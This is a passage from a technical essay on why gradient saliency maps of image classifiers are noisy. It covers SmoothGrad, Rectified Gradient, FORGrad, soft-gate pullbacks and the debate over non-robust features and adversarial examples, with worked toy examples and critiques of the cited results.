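Choosing $\sigma$ also determines which features of the function a map emphasises. Differentiation exaggerates fast waves and blurring suppresses them, so together they multiply a wave's height by

$$\omega\, e^{-\sigma^2\omega^2/2}$$

This is largest at $\omega = 1/\sigma$ and falls off for slower and faster waves, which is why Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour describe SmoothGrad as a band-pass filter. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026) cite that description in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*. They also warn that SmoothGrad's maps can change drastically with $\sigma$, and that the noisy copies are unlike the data the network trained on. A user who settles on 15 per cent noise because the map looks plausible has also chosen which scale to explain on that basis.

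### When the map moves

Averaging works best when the noisy maps scatter around one fixed map, but Essafouri and colleagues found that noise can shift the map across the input. They studied a weather-forecasting network that combines convolution with attention and covers France on a grid with points about 2.5 kilometres apart. They computed the gradient of predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to the east-west wind at jet-stream height, before and after adding noise to the wind.

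Noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1 per cent moved the centre of the map by 10 to 15 kilometres on average, or about four to six grid points. When the network made a five-hour forecast by repeatedly using its own output as input, the shift grew to about 115 kilometres. Essafouri and colleagues trace the shift to pooling and attention. A little noise can change which value is largest in a max-pooling patch, which sends the whole backward signal to a different position. It can also change which parts of the input an attention layer draws on.

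Suppose five noisy copies each give a map with one bright spot, at five neighbouring positions. Their average is a smear a fifth as bright, which resembles none of the five maps. Essafouri and colleagues' method, WassersteinGrad, treats each map as a pile of sand and finds the pile that takes the least total movement to turn into all the others, measured by squared distance. In this example, the result is a single spot at the middle position. But if half the maps had their spot on an animal's head and half on its tail, the method would put the spot on the animal's back, where none of the gradients was large.

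WassersteinGrad's explanations were much more stable than SmoothGrad's, scoring about 21 times better on one measure of how much a map's pattern changes with the input. Its advantage in faithfulness was much smaller. For five-hour forecasts, it scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad scored 0.757, with standard errors of 0.016 and 0.017.

Essafouri and colleagues say that the displaced maps mark incorrect locations, because the forecast hardly changes when the maps move. Yet each map is the exact gradient at its own noisy input, so the finding is a problem for pointwise averaging more than for the raw gradient. The experiment tested only one weather model. Image classifiers also use pooling and attention, so their maps may well move in the same way.

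### Irrelevant features and pooling

Kim and colleagues instead attribute the noise to background features inside the network that the ReLU units fail to filter out. In Inception v4, a large ImageNet classifier, they saw that the backward signal through these features was faint near the output and grew layer by layer towards the input image.

The random-corner experiment supports this diagnosis less than it seems to, because it put the *same* random patch in every training picture. Pixels that never vary act as a constant, so the training loss doesn't push the network to become insensitive to them. A convolutional network also applies the same filters everywhere, so filters that are useful elsewhere will respond to the corner as well. We would therefore expect a non-zero gradient there even if the network had learned to ignore every irrelevant feature that varied during training. The better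 evidence is that the correct class stayed ahead, on average, while background activations were being switched off.

Kim and colleagues' remedy, Rectified Gradient, blocks the signal at unimportant units. Ordinary backpropagation passes a signal $R$ through a ReLU unit whenever the unit's activation $a$ is positive. Rectified Gradient passes it only if the product of the two exceeds a threshold:

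$$R_{\text{below}} = \begin{cases} R & \text{if } aR > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The product $aR$ is a rough estimate of how much the unit contributes to the score. The threshold is a percentile of these products, recalculated for each layer. Kim and colleagues mostly used the 98th percentile, so only the top 2 per cent of units in a layer let the signal through. Finally, the method multiplies the result by the picture and normally sets negative values to zero.

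On ImageNet photographs, this left almost no noise in the background. For a picture of a cabbage butterfly, thresholds between the 80th and 90th percentiles kept the butterfly and some nearby flowers or grass, while thresholds above the 95th narrowed the map to the spots on its wings. Kim and colleagues suggest that these spots may have influenced the decision most. For a fairer comparison, they also hid the weakest 95 per cent of values in the other methods' maps, but this didn't produce the same effect.

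Still, a rule that blocks 98 per cent of units tends to give a sparse map whatever the network computes. It can also remove real effects. For example, $S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has gradient $(1, -1)$ at $x = (1, 2)$. For the second unit, $aR$ is $2 \times (-1) = -2$, so even a threshold of zero blocks it. The signal that reaches the input is then $(1, 0)$, which omits the negative effect of $x_2$ on the score.

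Muzellec and colleagues blame striding (applying a filter only at some positions, such as every second one) as well as max-pooling. They measured how the strength of fine detail in the gradient changed from layer to layer of a ResNet50 and found a jump at each max-pooling step. An untrained ResNet50 showed a similar pattern. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling gave a clearly different result, and VGG16 behaved like ResNet50.

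An untrained network's gradients are also grainy, which is strong evidence that part of the grain has nothing to do with learning. A network with random weights hasn't learned to recognise a gazelle, so its grain can't show how a network recognises one. But the trained network contains the same layers, so the grain they cause is still part of its true sensitivity to the input.

Muzellec and colleagues' remedy is FORGrad, which removes all waves above a cut-off frequency from the gradient. To check that little is lost, they compared the network's actual output after a small change $\delta$ with the output that a filtered gradient predicts:

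$$S_c(x + \delta) \approx S_c(x) + \delta \cdot g_{\text{filtered}}$$

The error was very close to the unfiltered gradient's, and lower than with a zero gradient, a shuffled gradient or random noise. Results were similar for ConvNeXt and a vision transformer.

How much this establishes depends on which changes are tested. Suppose the gradient along four neighbouring pixels is $(3, 1, 3, 1)$, and filtering turns it into $(2, 2, 2, 2)$. If all four pixels brighten by 1, both gradients predict an increase of 8. If they change by $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ instead, the true gradient predicts an increase of 4 and the filtered one predicts no change. The fine-scale part of a gradient matters only for changes that also vary from pixel to pixel. Adversarial perturbations that follow the signs of the gradient vary in this way, so a filtered map is reliable for predicting the effects of broad changes but not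 of these attacks.

FORGrad chooses the cut-off for each network and explanation method by maximising a faithfulness score on training images. A map scores well if adding its highlighted pixels to a blank picture quickly raises the class probability and removing them from the original quickly lowers it. Muzellec and colleagues report that filtering improved this score for every gradient-based method. But the score may favour smooth maps, because removing pixels in the order a smooth map ranks them takes out whole patches, whereas a grainy map's top pixels are scattered and their neighbours carry much the same information. The score tests importance, so the improvement suggests that filtered gradients are better at finding important regions, but it is not evidence that the network ignores the detail the filter removed.

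### A warning from guided backpropagation

Guided backpropagation is an older method that also changes the backward pass. It lets a signal through a ReLU unit only if the unit was on and the signal is positive. Kim and colleagues prove that multiplying its output by the image and removing negative values gives the same result as Rectified Gradient with a threshold of zero.

Smilkov and colleagues found that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps of all the methods they compared, although it often failed on pictures with uniform backgrounds. It was also the worst at telling apart two objects of different classes in the same picture. They left the reason open, but the rule makes such confusion easy. Suppose two class logits are

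$$S_A = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2), \qquad S_B = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) - 3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$$

When both inputs are positive, the gradients for the two classes are $(1, -1)$ and $(1, -3)$. Guided backpropagation discards the negative signals and gives $(1, 0)$ for both classes, which removes the only difference between the gradients.

Kim and colleagues cite a 2018 proof by Nie and colleagues that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs the input image in a way unrelated to the network's decision. Randomisation tests have raised similar doubts. Changing the backward rule can produce crisp outlines of an object that explain nothing about the classification.

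Kim and colleagues argue that Rectified Gradient avoids this problem because its thresholds depend on activations and vary by layer, which violates the assumptions of the proof. Their results suggest that it only partly avoids it. With the threshold set between roughly the 20th and 80th percentiles, the maps looked like those of guided backpropagation multiplied by the picture, probably because most activations are zero and the threshold stays near zero. They had to set it above the 80th percentile to get maps that highlighted regions instead of reconstructing the picture.

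### Soft gates in the backward pass

The most ambitious version of the view treats the gradient's noise as hiding a simpler model inside the network. A ReLU unit acts on the backward signal as a hard gate, either fully open or fully closed. Satkiewicz (2025), in *Tapping Into the Black Box*, runs the network normally in the forward direction but replaces this gate in the backward pass with

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}(z / 0.3)$$

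where $z$ is the unit's input. At $z = 1$ the gate is 0.97 and at $z = -1$ it is 0.03, so strongly active and strongly inactive units behave almost as before. At $z = 0.1$ and $z = -0.1$ it is 0.58 and 0.42, where the ordinary gradient would use 1 and 0. Max-pooling gets the same treatment. For a patch with the values 0.50 and 0.49, the backward signal splits about 51 to 49 instead of going entirely to the larger value. Satkiewicz calls the resulting map an excitation pullback.

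Satkiewicz hypothesises that a stable set of open paths through the network forms early in training, mostly through strongly activated units. The on/off pattern for any one picture would then be a noisy version of that set. If so, a trained network behaves roughly like a linear model applied to a fixed, complicated transformation of the picture. Soft gates would recover that model by giving less weight to paths that are barely open and some weight to paths that are barely closed.

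The first evidence was visual. Satkiewicz applied the method to a pretrained ResNet50, VGG11 and DenseNet121, and changed pictures step by step in the direction of the pullback for a chosen class. Features specific to that class became clearly visible in every picture, whereas following the ordinary gradient left them barely discernible. The same setting, 0.3, worked for all three networks, and values between 0.15 and 0.5 also seemed to work well. Results of similar quality were harder to get with a newer set of ResNet50 weights. Satkiewicz suggests that the inputs to that network's units have a different distribution, and that a separate gate for each unit might help.

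In the later version of this work, written with Corizzo and Pietroń, the soft gate for ReLU is $\Phi(z/\tau)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\tau$ is 0.6. If one adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\tau$ to a ReLU unit's input $z$, the unit's average slope is exactly $\Phi(z/\tau)$, the probability that the noisy unit is on. Soft gates therefore average over noise at each unit separately, using only one backward pass, whereas SmoothGrad averages over noise added to the whole image. The two methods still give different maps, because the average of a product of slopes generally differs from the product of their averages.

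Satkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet pictures with ResNet50, VGG11 and PVT, a vision transformer. One of their measures, Infidelity, replaces patches of the picture with random values and compares the actual change in the score with the change that the map predicts:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(e \cdot I - (S_c(x) - S_c(x - I))\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $e$ is the map and $I$ is the change to the picture. Each map is first rescaled as favourably as possible, so that its overall size doesn't matter. Max Sensitivity measures the largest relative change in the map under small perturbations. Lower scores are better on both measures.

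| Method | Infidelity: ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT | Max Sensitivity: ResNet50 | VGG11 | PVT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 83.3 | 100.1 | 8.9 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| Soft pullback | 6.0 | 16.3 | 6.3 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 1.07 |
| Gradient ascent | 29.5 | 18.5 | 4.5 | 1.27 | 1.22 | 1.24 |
| PullbackAscent | 5.4 | 5.6 | 1.6 | 0.24 | 0.39 | 0.86 |

Gradient ascent takes five steps in the direction of the gradient, recalculating it each time, and uses the total change to the picture as the map. PullbackAscent does the same with soft pullbacks.

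Satkiewicz and colleagues also added soft gates to SmoothGrad and to FusionGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights as well as to the picture. They compared four methods in all, each with and without soft gates, on five measures and three networks. Soft gates improved 46 of the 60 results and worsened seven, and the other seven were inconclusive. Infidelity improved in all 12 comparisons. Five of the seven worse results were on one measure, which tests whether randomising pixels with larger values in the map changes the score more. Compared directly with the raw gradient, soft gates did better on 13 of 15 results, and both exceptions were on the transformer.

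### Where the improvement comes from

Satkiewicz and colleagues acknowledge that the exact pullback equals the raw gradient for a ReLU network. All of the improvement on ResNet50 and VGG11 therefore comes from departing from the function the network computes. Whether this makes the explanation more faithful depends on the test.

The function $S(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ has gradient $(1, 0)$ at $x = (1, -0.1)$, and its soft pullback there with $\tau = 0.6$ is $(0.95, 0.43)$. Raising $x_2$ by 0.05 has no effect on the output, as the gradient predicts. Raising it by 1 increases the output by 0.9, which is closer to the soft pullback's prediction of 0.43 than to the gradient's prediction of zero. The infidelity metric uses large random changes to whole patches, so it mostly tests predictions about large changes. The raw gradient's poor score confirms that it extrapolates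 badly to such changes, though it is still accurate for tiny ones.

Max Sensitivity measures stability, and a map that was identical for every picture would get a perfect score of 0. Soft gates lowered ResNet50's score from 0.95 to 0.12, which shows that they remove most of the instability, as expected from removing the jumps. ResNet50 improved less on a separate test of whether the regions a map marks affect the class score, where the correlation between a patch's weight in the map and its effect rose from 0.24 to 0.39. Satkiewicz and colleagues adapted the standard form of this test to images, and they caution that such scores measure faithfulness only under the particular changes they chose.

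The gradient-ascent method in the table uses only exact gradients, yet it cut Infidelity on VGG11 from 100.1 to 18.5, almost as much as soft gates did, and it beat soft gates on the transformer. This supports the general objection to relying on a single point. It also shows that Infidelity can fall sharply without a hidden model, since collecting ordinary gradients at five points is enough. Soft gates have a clearer advantage in stability, which gradient ascent made worse.

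PullbackAscent does less well on Random Logit, which measures the correlation between the map for the correct class and the map for a random other class. Values near zero are better. On VGG11 the average was 0.136 for PullbackAscent and 0.001 for gradient ascent. Satkiewicz and colleagues define the score as an absolute value, but absolute correlations that average 0.001 could not have the reported standard deviation of 0.07. The figures seem to be averages of signed correlations, which are hard to interpret because positive and negative values cancel. Combining each mean with its standard deviation gives a typical magnitude of about 0.07 for gradient ascent, 0.19 for PullbackAscent and 0.29 for the raw gradient. If the averages are signed, PullbackAscent is less specific to the class than gradient ascent and more specific than the raw gradient.

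The surrogate-function reply applies to soft pullbacks with extra force. SmoothGrad reports the gradient of a function one can write down, whereas a soft pullback is generally not the gradient of any function. In a true gradient, the effect of $x_2$ on the first entry must equal the effect of $x_1$ on the second. Consider

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)\big)$$

where $x_1$ is slightly negative and $x_2$ slightly positive. Raising $x_2$ increases the input to the outer unit, which opens its soft gate further and changes the first entry of the pullback. Raising $x_1$ while keeping it negative leaves the outer unit's input unchanged, because the forward pass still uses hard gates, so the second entry stays the same. Satkiewicz and colleagues count it as an advantage that softening only the backward pass leaves the network's predictions intact. The price is that the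 map's faithfulness can't follow from its definition and has to be shown by tests.

The hidden-model hypothesis itself has not yet been tested directly. Satkiewicz presented the class-specific pictures and the method's tolerance of different gates as validation, but both could occur without a stable selection of paths. Guided backpropagation shows that sharp features prove little, although soft pullbacks, unlike guided backpropagation, keep negative signals and visibly change with the class. Satkiewicz also cites findings by Lakshminarayanan and Singh that most of what a ReLU network learns is stored in its gates. This fits the hypothesis but doesn't show that the gates settle early or that the trained network approximates a linear model built from them.

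The later version leaves a systematic investigation of this idea to future work. One could test it directly by saving copies of a network throughout training and checking whether its units' on/off patterns for the same pictures settle early around a common pattern. The next step would be to build the linear model that the hypothesis describes and measure how often it agrees with the full network on new pictures, including those the network gets wrong.

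## Whether adversarial examples show that the noise matters to ordinary predictions

Adversarial examples are the usual evidence that gradient noise is more than a nuisance. If an attacker can change a network's answer by following the noise, the network must be using those pixels, or so the argument goes. It runs together three claims:

- The gradient predicts how the score responds to tiny changes in the picture. This is true by definition.
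- An attacker who chooses tiny changes carefully can alter the prediction. Many experiments have established this for ordinary image classifiers.
- The noisy pixels helped produce the prediction that the network made for the unaltered picture.

The claim about the unaltered picture doesn't follow from the other two. An attack shows what would happen if certain pixels changed, but in the original picture they haven't changed. Whether those pixels contributed to the original prediction depends on how their values vary among ordinary pictures, which the gradient doesn't measure.

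### A direction that no real input takes

Suppose a classifier has two inputs, $a$ and $b$, and answers "gazelle" when this score is positive:

$$S = a + 50b$$

Suppose also that $b = 0$ for every real input. The gradient is $(1, 50)$ everywhere, so $b$ would be fifty times as bright as $a$ on a gradient map. An attacker who raises $b$ by 0.02 raises the score by 1, as much as raising $a$ by 1 would. Yet $b$ has never affected a prediction on real data, since every real input would get the same score if $b$'s weight were 0 or −50. Training wouldn't correct the weight, just as it left Kim and colleagues' network sensitive to a corner that was the same in every training picture.

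Most possible grids of pixel values look like static, and only a tiny fraction are real photographs. Researchers call the set of real photographs the *data manifold*. An *off-manifold direction* is one that leads away from this set. In the example, the data manifold is the line $b = 0$, and $b$ is an off-manifold direction.

The gradient correctly shows that this classifier is sensitive to $b$, and a map without $b$ would hide that weakness, as Ross and Doshi-Velez warned. But sensitivity is different from importance, and $b$ had nothing to do with why any real input was classified as a gazelle. An explanation of ordinary predictions should therefore leave $b$ out.

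Suppose the classifier stays the same but the data change, so that $a$ is 1 for gazelles and −1 for everything else, and $b$ is 0.02 for gazelles and −0.02 for everything else. The term $50b$ now contributes 1 or −1, as much as $a$ does. The gradient is still $(1, 50)$, and $b$ is as easy to attack as before. So we can't determine from a gradient map or a successful attack whether $b$ matters to ordinary predictions. For real image classifiers, the dispute is over whether photographs are more like the first dataset or this one.

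### Training on the wrong labels

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that photographs contain many faint patterns that really do predict the class. They define a feature as any function $f$ of the picture, scaled to have a mean of zero and a variance of one. With two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

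$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\, f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0$$

It is *robustly useful* if it still correlates with the label after an attacker has made the worst allowed change $\delta$ to each picture:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\delta}\; y\, f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0$$

A *non-robust feature* is useful but fails this second condition. In the dataset where $b$ is 0.02 or −0.02, with equal numbers of each class, the feature $50b$ equals the label, so its usefulness is 1. If an attacker can move $b$ by 0.03, its usefulness falls to $1 - 1.5 = -0.5$, and the feature points to the wrong class.

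To test whether real pictures have such features, Ilyas and colleagues started with an ordinary trained classifier. For each training picture, they picked a target class, computed a small perturbation that made the classifier answer with that class, and relabelled the perturbed picture with the target. A picture labelled "frog" might therefore still look like a dog. They trained a new network from scratch on these relabelled pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels.

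In one version, they picked the target at random. In the other, they used a fixed permutation, so that every dog became a "frog", every frog a "horse" and so on. They used CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes:

| Training pictures for the new network | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, true labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
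| Perturbed pictures, random target labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed pictures, permuted labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The 43.7 per cent is the most surprising figure, because guessing gives 10 per cent on CIFAR-10 and the visible content of the training pictures was misleading. A network that learned to recognise dogs by their ears and tails would call every dog in the test set a frog. To classify the test pictures correctly, a network had to learn from the perturbations in the training pictures, and what it learned had to apply to unperturbed pictures.

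The two-input classifier shows why this result means that the perturbations must contain patterns that also vary between the classes in ordinary photographs. Suppose all real data lay on $b = 0$, and someone ran the permuted version with two classes. A new network could learn from $b$, which gives no information because it is zero in every test input, or from $a$, which now points to the wrong class. Either way it would do no better than guessing.

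Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) reply to critics in *Discussion and Author Responses* by describing the question as one of "sensitivity vs reliance", and they take the experiment to show reliance. Ilyas and colleagues also argue that no explanation can be both faithful and meaningful to people as long as networks rely on non-robust features. They include SmoothGrad among the methods that hide features a network uses to make predictions.

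I would draw a weaker conclusion about any particular picture. The first network responds to the faint patterns, since the attack worked by changing them, and the patterns vary in ordinary photographs, so they probably contribute something to its ordinary predictions. But the experiment doesn't measure how much. Suppose $a$ is 1 and $b$, a faint predictive pattern, is 0.02. Then $b$ contributes half the score of a classifier that computes $a + 50b$, but only an eleventh of the score of one that computes $a + 5b$. An attack could exploit $b$ in both classifiers.

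Faint patterns can also be smooth. An attack that pushes a picture of a dog towards the label "plane" might slightly tint the whole picture blue, because planes usually appear against the sky. Averaging or filtering a gradient map would leave such a tint in. The replies do discuss some evidence about fine detail from Dan Hendrycks and Justin Gilmer, who showed that networks can learn to classify pictures from the high-frequency part alone. Some fine detail is therefore predictive, though a network trained only on fine detail may use it much more than an ordinary one does.

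### Attacks that teach a new network nothing

The replies appeared in a discussion that the online journal *Distill* published in August 2019. One worry was that an attack might strengthen visible features as well as faint ones. An attack on $a + 50b$ mostly changes $b$, but it also moves $a$ towards the target class, by a fiftieth as much. With random labels, $a$ has no other relation to the target, so a new network can learn from this small change. It would then use $a$ to classify ordinary inputs correctly, even if $b$ were always zero.

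Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect by training a linear model that could use only robust features. With random labels, it reached 23.5 per cent on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures, so robust features could account for a good part of the 63.3 per cent. They could account for more, because a linear model extracts only some of the available information. With permuted labels, the same test gave 6.8 per cent, worse than guessing. The 43.7 per cent result is therefore much stronger evidence for non-robust features than the 63.3 per cent result.

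*Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) points out that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust even when its usefulness and fragility come from different parts. On data where $b$ is always zero, $a + 50b$ qualifies, but it is useful only because $a$ predicts the label and fragile only because an attacker can reverse it by changing $b$. Engstrom and colleagues accept that the definition allows this, but reply that the permuted experiment rules it out as an explanation of their result. An attack would change only $b$, so a new network would learn to associate $a$ with the wrong class and would fail on ordinary pictures.

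Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed attacks that do behave like changes to a useless $b$. He trained one ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 as the target and ten others from different random starting weights. His attack minimised

$$L(f, x, t) + \mathbb{E}_i\big[L(f_i, x, y)\big]$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target class, $y$ the true class and $f_i$ the other networks. The first term pushes $f$ towards the wrong answer, while the second keeps the others right. He compared this with a standard attack that minimises only the first term, and limited the overall length of the perturbation to the same value in both.

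The standard attack fooled its target 99.9 per cent of the time, and the same perturbations fooled a newly trained network 82.5 per cent of the time. Nakkiran's attack fooled its target 99.3 per cent of the time but a new network only 1.7 per cent of the time. He then repeated the permuted-label experiment. Networks trained on the standard attack's pictures got 33.2 per cent of ordinary test pictures right, compared with 2.8 per cent for networks trained on his. On 70.8 per cent of the test pictures, the networks trained on his gave the wrong label that the permutation had assigned, as one would expect if they had learned only from the visible content.

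A network can therefore be very sensitive in ways that an attacker can exploit but from which another network learns nothing about photographs. Nakkiran suggests treating the gradient as the sum of an on-manifold part that carries features and a random off-manifold part. This fits the finding by Woerl and colleagues that the gradients of separately trained networks differ more than they agree. But an attack that fools only one network need not be off-manifold. When separate networks each use a different one of four identical inputs, changing one input fools only the network that uses it, even though that network relies on it for every prediction. The failed retraining is therefore better evidence of an off-manifold part than the attack's failure to transfer.

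Nakkiran also built a dataset with no faint predictive patterns. Its pictures are entirely black or entirely white, apart from a little random noise in each pixel, and 10 per cent of them are mislabelled. A simple linear classifier could resist any change of up to 0.9 per pixel, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. A ResNet18 was robust after a single pass through the data, but once it had been trained to fit 99.9 per cent of 10,000 training pictures, changes of 0.01 per pixel could flip its prediction on almost every test picture. It had become fragile by memorising the wrong labels, which takes very sharp changes in the score. Successful attacks therefore don't prove that a task depends on faint pixel patterns.

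Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not that all do. This resolves most of the disagreement. On this account, some of a network's sensitivity comes from useful features and some does not, and a raw gradient adds the two together without distinguishing them.

### Useful to which kind of learning?

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested whether non-robust features help with anything except supervised classification, where a network learns from labels. They used another method from Ilyas and colleagues, in which the experimenter alters a picture until a standard network's internal representation of it matches that of a picture from the intended class. To a person, the altered picture shows little sign of that class. Li and colleagues trained networks on such pictures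 in four ways. One used labels, and in the other three, which were self-supervised, the network learned by matching altered copies of a picture, filling in missing patches or removing added noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to the features each self-supervised network had learned.

Li and colleagues scored each result as a fraction of the accuracy the same method reached with natural pictures. On Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust features scored 0.645 when the network learned with labels but 0.074 when it learned by matching altered copies. Robust features, extracted from an adversarially trained network, scored 0.880 and 0.775. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust features and 0.791 for robust ones. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of learning.

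Despite the paper's title, this result gives critics of the raw gradient little support. A classifier trained with labels may rely heavily on a shortcut that is useless for filling in missing patches, and a faithful explanation of that classifier would have to include the shortcut. The result bears on whether the patterns are informative about dogs and frogs in general, but it doesn't show whether they influence a supervised network's ordinary predictions.

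*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates attacks that use non-robust features from "adversarial bugs" that don't, much as Nakkiran did. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) extends the argument for faint features to medical images and notes that such features look like noise when isolated. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) proposes another cause of adversarial examples. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. This interference could make the network sensitive to a pattern for reasons unrelated to the pattern's usefulness.

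### Splitting the gradient in two

Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, measured how much of a class-logit gradient points off the data manifold. An image's *tangent space* is the set of directions in which it can change slightly and remain realistic. Any gradient splits into a part within that space and a part perpendicular to it. For example, the function $a + 50b$ has gradient $(1, 50)$. If the data lie on the line $b = 0$, the part within the tangent space is $(1, 0)$ and the perpendicular part is $(0, 50)$.

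Nobody has a formula for the manifold of real photographs, so Bordt and colleagues made pictures whose manifold they knew. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture into a few numbers and then rebuilds it, on handwritten digits. They used the rebuilding half to generate new digits from ten numbers each. The new pictures have 1,024 pixels but only ten independent directions of realistic change. A classifier trained on them was more than 99 per cent accurate. For its gradient $g$, they computed

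$$\frac{\lVert g_{\text{tangent}} \rVert}{\lVert g \rVert}$$

The average tangent fraction was 0.31, compared with about 0.1 for a random vector, so the gradient follows the data to some extent. But these fractions are ratios of lengths, and the squares of the tangent and perpendicular fractions add up to one. A gradient with a tangent fraction of 0.31 therefore has a perpendicular fraction of 0.95. Adversarial training raised the tangent fraction to 0.68, which still leaves a perpendicular fraction of 0.73.

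This is the closest parallel in a trained network to the $a + 50b$ example. The classifier was trained only on images on the manifold, yet most of its gradient pointed off it. Bordt and colleagues prove that even a classifier that makes no errors can have a gradient that lies in the tangent space for about half the inputs and is perpendicular to it for nearly all the rest.

A perpendicular gradient can still describe what a classifier uses, because manifolds curve. Suppose all the data lie on a circle of radius 1, and the classifier separates right from left with the score $S = x_1$. At the point $(1, 0)$, the only realistic small changes are up and down, but the gradient $(1, 0)$ points off the circle. Its tangent fraction is zero, even though the classifier uses only $x_1$. The perpendicular part has no effect on score differences between a picture and its nearest realistic neighbours,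 but it may matter to score differences between distant pictures.

The digit result is also hard to extend to photographs. Bordt and colleagues did the same analysis with CIFAR-10 pictures, but they used copies that an autoencoder had rebuilt from 144 numbers. An autoencoder discards most fine detail, so the copies would largely lack any faint predictive patterns of the kind Ilyas and colleagues found. A direction that is off-manifold for the copies could be one in which the original photographs vary.

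Bordt and colleagues side with the critics. They hold that parts of a map with no meaningful relation to the data don't explain anything, "even if they were highly salient to the model". In their user study, people judged the tangent part of a map to be more structured in 580 of 600 comparisons and never chose the perpendicular part. But they concede that even a random vector looks structured when projected into the tangent space, so the study is evidence about plausibility. They treat lying in the tangent space as necessary for an explanation but not sufficient, since a random tangent vector has no connection with the network.

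### Taking the noise out of the picture

The direct way to settle a given case is to remove the noisy component from the picture and see whether the prediction changes. Write the gradient as $g = g_s + g_n$, where $g_n$ is the part that someone calls noise and $g_s$ is perpendicular to it. The noisy part could be the high frequencies or the off-manifold directions. Then take out of the picture whatever it has along $g_n$, relative to the average picture $\bar{x}$:

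$$x' = x - \frac{(x - \bar{x}) \cdot g_n}{\lVert g_n \rVert^2}\, g_n$$

If the score is linear, it falls by exactly $(x - \bar{x}) \cdot g_n$. For the score $a + 50b$ with $g_n = (0, 50)$, the drop is zero if $b$ is always zero. If $b$ is 0.02 for gazelles and −0.02 for the rest, a gazelle's score falls from 2 to 1. The test therefore distinguishes the two datasets, which neither the gradient nor the attack could do.

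The label stays "gazelle" in both cases, so one should measure the change in the log-odds too. A deep network isn't linear, and its gradient may change direction as the image changes, so one has to run the network on $x'$ to get the actual output. It would also help to remove random directions from the image, changing it by the same amount, to check whether the output changes merely because the picture looks odd.

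It isn't clear that anyone has run this test with the noise in each picture's own gradient. Kim and colleagues ran a related test, switching off background activations inside a network, but it doesn't separate noise from signal within the object. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, came closer. They collected the perturbations that an attack called DeepFool found for many pictures and identified the directions these had most in common. Then they projected unaltered pictures onto those directions, discarding everything else, and measured the network's accuracy.

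Jetley and colleagues found that networks could often classify pictures about as well as before using only a fairly small number of attack directions. The directions that attacks used least contributed little. In related tests, Simonyan and colleagues' gradient maps were concentrated in the same directions as the attacks. These results are the best direct evidence that networks use the directions in which they are vulnerable. But Jetley and colleagues looked for what many perturbations share. This tends to lose whatever is peculiar to one picture, including much of the noise that would be in its map. They also found that attacks worked best within sets of directions that preserved the recognisable object, so those directions can hardly consist only of static. The networks they tested, such as AlexNet, are also old.

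In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,000 unaltered ImageNet photographs by whether a standard ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained one classified them correctly, then removed the photographs' fine detail and ran the standard network again. This is a fair test of grain because the fine-scale part of a gradient responds only to fine detail in the picture.

Both networks had classified 33,071 photographs correctly. After a filter removed all frequencies above about 45 per cent of the maximum, the standard network still classified 85.1 per cent of these correctly, so at least 74 per cent of all its correct predictions survived. Similarly, when Jetley and colleagues shrank photographs from 227 to 100 pixels a side and enlarged them again, which removes roughly the same frequencies, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.8 to 48.1 per cent. For most pictures, then, the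 finest detail wasn't necessary to the label, though it may have added to the score.

On the 5,002 photographs that only the standard network had classified correctly, its accuracy fell to 23.7 per cent with a stronger filter, which removed everything above about 27 per cent of the maximum frequency. Zhang and colleagues overstate this result when they say that such predictions rely entirely on high-frequency shortcuts, because nearly a quarter were still correct and so strong a filter also removes detail that people can see. They don't give the corresponding figure for the photographs that both networks classified correctly, so the effect of the stronger filter on ordinary cases is unknown.

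Fine detail sometimes seemed to cause errors. Among 2,140 photographs that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly, the milder filter corrected the standard network's label in 31.8 per cent of cases. But after 2 per cent was cropped from the edges, about a third of the photographs also no longer fitted that description, in some cases perhaps because the adversarially trained network began to fail. Many of them probably lie so close to a decision boundary that almost any small change alters the label. Zhang and colleagues also transplanted the fine detail of these photographs onto others that both networks had classified correctly. The standard network then repeated the wrong label it had given the original photograph only 0.17 per cent of the time, so the effect of the detail depended on the rest of the picture it came from.

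## What makes gradients come out clean

Researchers can also study the noise by changing the network instead of the explanation method. Mehrpanah and colleagues did this on a small scale by smoothing the ReLU. Retraining can reduce the noise much more, even with the same architecture.

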